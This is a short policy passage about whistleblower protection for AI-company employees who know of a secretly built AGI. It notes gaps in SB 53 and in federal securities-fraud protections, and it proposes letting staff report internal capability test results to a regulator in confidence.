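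Employees may know about a withheld AGI before any outsider does. SB 53 protects some staff at AI developers who report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law, but an employee who revealed only that the company had secretly built AGI might not qualify, because the secret could be lawful and the employee might not think the system dangerous. Federal protection for people who report securities fraud would help if the company had misled its investors, but not if it had only kept quiet. Legislators could close this gap by protecting employees who tell a regulator, in confidence, that an internal model has passed a stated level on stated tests. The employee would be reporting test results, and the regulator could ask the company for the records.
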